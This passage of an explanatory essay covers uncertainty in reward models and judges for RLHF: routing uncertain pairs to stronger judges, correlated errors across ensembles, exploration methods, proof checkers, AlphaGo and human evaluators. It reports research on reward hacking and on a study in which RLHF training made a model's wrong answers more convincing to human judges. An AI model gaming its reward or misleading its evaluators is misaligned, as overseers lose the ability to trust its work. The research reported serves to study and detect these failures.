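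Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a small model to compare two responses. They used a related measure to find the pairs it was least certain about, then sent those to a slower, stronger judge, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of ranked pairs.

| Pairs sent to the stronger judge | Most uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
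|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| 9% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| 24% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% |

Sending a quarter of the pairs to the stronger judge brought two-thirds of the possible gain. On a harder benchmark, sending 44% of pairs raised accuracy from 68.0% to 81.9%, compared with 77.1% when the pairs were chosen at random. The effect on a policy trained with these judgments was smaller. Its win rate on a chat benchmark was 28.1% without the stronger judge, 29.8% when that judge judged the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when it judged about as many random pairs.

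Distance can also reveal over-optimisation. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measured how far responses lay from those of the reference policy inside a specially designed reward model. Responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking were consistently much further away than normal ones, although any hacking that GPT-4 missed would have counted as normal.

These benchmarks change prompts and responses together, so they don't show whether the newer methods are better at detecting unfamiliar prompts or unfamiliar responses. No method is clearly best either. In *RewardUQ*, the ranking of methods depended on the dataset and the size of the model, and the choice of method mattered less than whether training had started from a language model already tuned to score responses.

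### When every judge makes the same mistake

Developers can also train several reward models and treat disagreement among them as a warning. If five models score a response 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the data evidently wasn't enough to determine its score. If all five give it 0.9, either the data was enough or the models share an error.

Each model's error is $b + e_i$, where $b$ is common to all the models and $e_i$ is its own. Averaging the models shrinks the effect of the $e_i$ but does not change $b$, and the models' disagreement reflects only the $e_i$. If $b$ is 0.3 and the individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 25 models will be about 0.3 too high, give or take 0.02. A developer who subtracts one standard deviation of the disagreement will still overrate the response by about 0.2.

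Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove a matching result for policies. As an ensemble grows, a policy trained on its average score approaches the policy that would result from training on the models' expected score. This removes reward hacking if the expected score is right, but if that score is wrong, the policy converges on the mistake.

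Models share errors because they share data and pretraining. For example, every predictor fitted to the desk's log with the two features would predict the same 30% success rate for call-backs as for troubleshooting on billing queries. Varying the pretraining only partly helps. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) tested ensembles with separately pretrained members and ensembles with shared pretraining, and several real reward hacks survived.

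Disagreement between reward models can also be misleading, because reward scores have no natural zero. Two models can give very different scores and still rank every response the same way. Xu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing responses directly. Disagreement can also conflict with another warning sign, distance from the training data. In *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), policies trained with a stronger penalty for leaving the reference policy wrote responses closer to the reward models' training data, but the ensemble disagreed more about them.

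Judges from different companies might seem safer, but their errors are correlated too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models labelled about 1,000 items, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The number of independent votes that $k$ such judges are worth is

$$\frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6 independent votes. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong option. Better models may not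 fix this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree more often when both are wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why choosing a judge from another family of models has so little effect. If two judges accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

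$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation $\rho$ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept only from 9.8% to 8.2%. In tests of 15 models, researchers used activation probes as judges and paired models from different families. With one kind of probe, this pairing lowered the correlation by the same amount, and the share fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, the share rose slightly.

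Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. For example, a judge that accepts two opposite claims about which of 61 and 72 is larger must be wrong about one of them. This check misses consistent errors, so Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find false claims that both judges had accepted. The detector worked poorly on new datasets, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.66, compared with 0.82 on familiar ones.

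### Abstaining, scoring low or asking

After a warning, the desk can either abstain from judging the call-back and choose among the actions it knows, or give the call-back a low estimate, as pessimistic methods do. With no call-backs in the log, both approaches lead to a refund. They differ once there is some evidence. If 39 of 40 call-backs had succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would start at 0.87, so under a pessimistic rule the desk would choose a call-back over a refund. If it instead abstained on any action with fewer than 100 records, it would still choose the refund.

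For a monitor, by contrast, the cautious choice is a high suspicion score, because a low one lets the action through. An operator who gets a warning should therefore hold the action until someone has examined it.

Neither abstaining nor giving a low estimate adds data to the log. If the desk had instead called back 5% of its billing customers from the start and tossed its coin for the rest, a log of 5,000 queries would contain about 125 call-backs.

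| | If call-backs solve 90% | If call-backs solve 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved during logging, compared with the coin alone | 44 more | 56 fewer |
| Typical 95% range for the call-back rate | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| Resulting range for the manager's proposal | 0.76 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.56 |

The last row treats the other success rates as known. Without any call-backs, the range of 0.51 to 0.81 included the refund policy's 0.75, so it couldn't show which policy was better. With 125 call-backs, the choice is clear either way. In the good case, the proposal solves 150 more problems than the refund policy in every 5,000 queries, well above the 56 that the desk risked. The largest importance weight for a call-back would be $0.6/0.05 = 12$, so IPS would work too. But if call-backs solved 85% of billing problems, 125 would probably be too few to show that they beat refunds.

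### Spending trials where the log is silent

Giving each new action a fixed 5% of traffic doesn't scale, since twenty new actions would take up all of it. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that runs trials only on actions the log doesn't cover well. It keeps a range of plausible rewards for each action and picks the action with the highest upper end, the opposite of pessimism. If the log already gives a good estimate of that action's reward, the algorithm uses the estimate instead of running a trial. Otherwise it takes the action, observes the reward and narrows the range.

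At the desk, an untried call-back starts with a success-rate range of 0 to 1, so the algorithm ranks it above a refund and tries it. If three of the first ten call-backs succeed, the range narrows to roughly 0.07 to 0.65, and the algorithm returns to refunds. The trial leaves about five more problems unsolved than refunds would have.

The guarantee limits the total regret over all rounds. Learning about $K$ actions from scratch over $T$ rounds costs on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$. If the log gives the rewards of $L$ actions to within $\varepsilon$, and only $T'$ rounds need a trial, the cost is on the order of

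$$\varepsilon\,(T - T') + \sqrt{(K-L)\,T'}.$$

Ignoring constants, learning from scratch with 100 actions and 10,000 rounds gives a regret of 1,000. If the log covers 90 of the actions to within $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and 1,000 rounds need a trial, the regret falls to $90 + 100 = 190$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it returns to 1,000, so a log that looks adequate but isn't can cancel the whole improvement. The analysis also assumes that records of one action give no information about another, so every new action needs its own trials. Assuming that unknown actions are good until they are tried is a bad rule when a single trial could do serious harm.

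### Choosing which responses to rank

Language model developers have an advantage here because annotators can judge responses that no user ever receives, but developers must still decide which responses to show them. Collecting rankings of the current policy's responses helps, but Li and Yan (2025) show in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that this can fail even when the algorithm is designed to favour uncertain responses.

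Suppose that, of three responses, A is the best and B and C are equally bad, and that the early rankings include only B and C. The algorithm has no data comparing either with A, so it scores both optimistically and keeps sampling them. Annotators then compare B with C repeatedly, which gives no information about A. Li and Yan prove that this happens with a probability of at least 16%, and that it can last for $\tfrac12 e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$ rounds, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward and $\beta$ is the coefficient of the KL penalty. With $r_{\max} = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is about 11,000 rounds.

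Comparing each new response with one from the reference policy can also fail. If the reference policy mostly writes bad responses, the new one nearly always wins, and the comparisons don't show which of two good responses is better. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it, so the standard rises during training. Their regret bound grows with the number of rankings as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$ and avoids the exponential dependence on $r_{\max}/\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, halving the average loss per round takes about 4.3 times as many rankings. But the proof covers only a single prompt, and the bound grows at least with the square of the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text.

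Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. They prove that a learner can follow its current best estimate, with no bonus for uncertainty, and its regret will grow only logarithmically with the number of rounds. The KL penalty makes this possible. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy's probability for any response differs from the reference policy's by at most a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, so every response the reference policy can produce keeps some chance of appearing.

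That factor also appears in the regret bound, and at $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 22,000. The guarantee therefore allows a long delay before a rare response is first ranked. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, so does every policy covered by the theorem. Greedy sampling will then never show that response to an annotator, so someone has to write it or obtain it from another model.

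### Checks that work on any action

Some evaluators don't learn from examples. Liu and colleagues describe rule-based checkers that run a program against tests or compare an answer with a known solution. Their verdicts don't depend on whether a response resembles earlier ones, but they need a specification or a reference answer, and many tasks have neither. Tests can also miss errors, as they did with the programs that passed visible tests but failed hidden ones.

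A proof checker confirms that each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules, so it will accept a valid proof however strange the argument is, without a record of similar proofs. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026) that the disproof had passed the proof checker Lean.

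The rules of logic take the place of support here, but they only determine whether a proof is valid. Lean can't check whether the formal statement matches the conjecture mathematicians had in mind. If someone had mistyped a definition and made the statement easy to refute, Lean would have accepted a refutation of the wrong statement. People must also decide whether a theorem is worth proving and whether its proof explains anything. Most requests to a language model have no formal statement to check.

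Games are a middle case, because the rules determine who won but not how good a single move was. DeepMind trained one network in its Go program AlphaGo to predict human players' moves, and trained another on games AlphaGo had played against itself to predict the winner from a position. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo's 37th move was one that its model of human play gave a human about a one in ten thousand chance of playing. Cade Metz reported in *In Two Moves, AlphaGo and Lee Sedol Redefined the Future* (2016) that one commentator thought the move was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

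A judge that scored moves by their resemblance to human play would have rejected this one. AlphaGo could value it because self-play had supplied outcomes from positions that human games rarely reach, and because a search could examine what might follow. The desk would get the same kind of evidence by trying call-backs. But self-play has gaps too. In the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost, Lee played a move that AlphaGo had also rated at about one in ten thousand. According to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, AlphaGo's estimate of its chances of winning was still about 70% just after the move and collapsed only about eight moves later.

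### Human judges

The commentator's reaction to move 37 suggests that people can also misjudge unfamiliar actions. Experts also learn from past cases, so a professional who has never seen a good move of some kind may mistake it for a blunder. People can also make the opposite error and approve bad work because it has the familiar signs of quality.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured over-optimisation against human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They asked people to judge a language model's answers to questions about long texts and its solutions to programming problems, before and after the model was trained on human-style feedback. Training made the answers more convincing but no more correct. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems.

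The judges had only about three to ten minutes per answer, so the study doesn't separate the effects of unfamiliarity from those of limited time. With more time, a reviewer could run a program on inputs she chose or check a quotation against the source text. Those checks provide evidence about the answer even if she has never seen one like it.
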